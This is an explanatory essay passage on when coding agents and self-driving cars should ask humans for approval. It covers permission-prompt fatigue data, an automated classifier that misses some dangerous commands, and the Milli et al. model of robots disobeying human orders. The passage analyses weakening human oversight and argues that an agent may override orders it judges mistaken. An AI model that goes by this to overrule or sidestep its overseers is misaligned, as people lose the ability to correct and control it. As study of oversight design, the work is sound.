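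Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

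The testers weren't protecting their own code, so real users may be more careful. The decline could also come from the time spent working rather than the number of prompts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check as an alternative to manual approval.

If the decline comes from the prompts, each unnecessary request makes the next answer less valuable. If the helper never blocks a good action, the earlier formula for p − h reduces to pa, where a is the share of the agent's errors that the helper catches. Asking is then worthwhile when paL > k. If an error causes a loss of L = 1,000 and asking causes a loss of k = 2, the agent should ask at a risk above 1.2% when the helper catches 17% of errors, but only above 4% when the helper catches 5%.

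An agent that asks less can prevent more harm if users become less likely to catch dangerous commands as they see more prompts. Suppose the 150th of 200 commands in a session is dangerous. If the agent asks about every command, the user has already seen 149 prompts and has a 5% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Another agent asks about one command in ten and has an 80% chance of including the dangerous one. If its user, after only about 15 prompts, still catches 17% of the dangerous commands the agent asks about, the chance of stopping this one is about 14% (80% × 17%).

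The automated check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The software developer Willison agrees that this is better than constant approvals but points out that 11% still got through. Human review would have added little because the testers did worst where the classifier failed, much like a driver and a car with shared blind spots. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%) but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%).

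People may also switch off an agent's requests if it makes too many. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. An agent that asks too often may therefore get less supervision than one that asks only about serious risks.

### How coding agents and their users share the work

Earlier data from the same product show how supervision changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

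Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were:

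| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offering a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Requesting missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Getting approval before an action | 11% |

A language model sorted the stops into these groups, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data therefore show how often the agent defers and why, but not how often deferring improved the result.

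### When a robot should disobey

An agent that always follows the helper's answer also gives up anything it knows better. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The chance that they order action a is proportional to

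exp(Q(a) / β),

where Q(a) is the action's value to the human and β measures how erratic the human is. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the human orders the better one 88% of the time if β is 0.5 and 62% of the time if β is 2.

The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The robot observes the features but doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from the human's orders. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the human has just ordered something else.

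Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model and makes the best use of all past orders, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the human never errs. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when it is right. The robot eventually gains more from disobeying an erratic human than a careful one, but it needs longer to learn what the erratic one wants. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

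### Why a missing feature favours obedience

In simulations, however, a robot whose model left out features that matter to the human obeyed less than it should have, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient at first, but it still reached the best possible result in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

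In the earlier retraining example, one in 100 apparent white vans is an ambulance. Driving past an ambulance has a loss of 50, and pulling over unnecessarily has a loss of 1. Suppose a passenger orders the car to drive on or pull over and is wrong 1% of the time. A car that always obeys has a total expected loss of about 15 over 1,000 such vehicles.

A car that can't detect ambulances receives the order "drive on" about 98% of the time in situations that look identical to it. It infers that the passenger prefers to drive on and treats "pull over" as a slip, so it drives past all ten ambulances, for a loss of 500. If it could detect ambulances, it could learn to correct the passenger's slips and bring the loss close to 0.

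Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during an initial period and checks whether any set of weights would make each ordered action the best one. If too many orders fail this check, the robot's features can't explain what the human wants, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

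But this test would probably miss the ambulance. There is a 90% chance that none of the first ten vehicles is an ambulance. Even if one is, "pull over" passes the check, because a passenger who always likes to pull over would give the same order. The car can detect the problem only by comparing orders for vehicles that look the same, as Basich and colleagues do to find inconsistent feedback.

The model also has no penalty for querying the human, who gives an order at every step. It therefore covers how much weight an agent should give an answer, but not whether the agent should have asked for one.

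*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an insurance industry research institute, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Handing control to an average driver at random moments would therefore probably make these cars less safe. Handing over could still help in particular situations, because a car that is safer on average can be worse than a person at, for example, recognising an ambulance.

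### When a rare catastrophe justifies constant asking

The argument for asking often is that an unnecessary query wastes only a few seconds, while a necessary one might save a life. By the rule above, an agent can make up to aL/k queries for each error it would otherwise commit. If an error has a loss of 100,000, a query has a loss of 2 and the helper catches 90% of errors, the limit is 45,000 queries. An agent that errs once in 10,000 decisions should then ask every time, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 queries are unnecessary.

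Uncertainty about the risk strengthens this argument. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.002%. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings at dark signals led to a serious crash, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.04%, which is some 20 times that threshold. Lowering the limit to 0.002% would take about 135,000 crossings without a serious crash. Remote staff also confirmed some of the 7,000 crossings, so the record doesn't measure the risk of crossing without help.

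But frequent asking can lengthen the wait for each answer and reduce the share of errors the helper catches. The table combines the 21-minute wait with the 5% catch rate that Anthropic measured late in a session. The loss from an error is 100,000 throughout.

| Helper | Errors caught | Price of a query | Worthwhile queries per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, no queue | 90% | 2 | 45,000 |
| Alert, 21-minute wait | 90% | 33 | About 2,700 |
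| Tired, no queue | 5% | 2 | 2,500 |
| Tired, 21-minute wait | 5% | 33 | About 150 |

If an agent that errs once in 10,000 decisions can only ask every time or act alone, it should ask in the first case and act alone in the other three.

Waiting for help can also cause a catastrophe. In the San Francisco outage, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, or about one for every 530 recorded stops. This ratio is only a rough guide, because some of the stops had nothing to do with requests for help. But if a request leads to a stop with that much risk, asking is worthwhile only if the answer prevents comparable harm at least once in 530 times. The case for asking doesn't get stronger here as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because waiting can cause one that is just as serious.

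An agent can avoid much of this conflict by moving to a safe place before it waits. Suppose a car pulls over to the roadside, where it no longer blocks traffic, so each second of waiting adds a loss of 0.005 instead of 0.025. A 21-minute wait then raises the total loss from a query to only about 8. With an alert helper, up to about 12,000 queries per error are worthwhile, so a car that errs once in 10,000 decisions can keep asking even during a surge.
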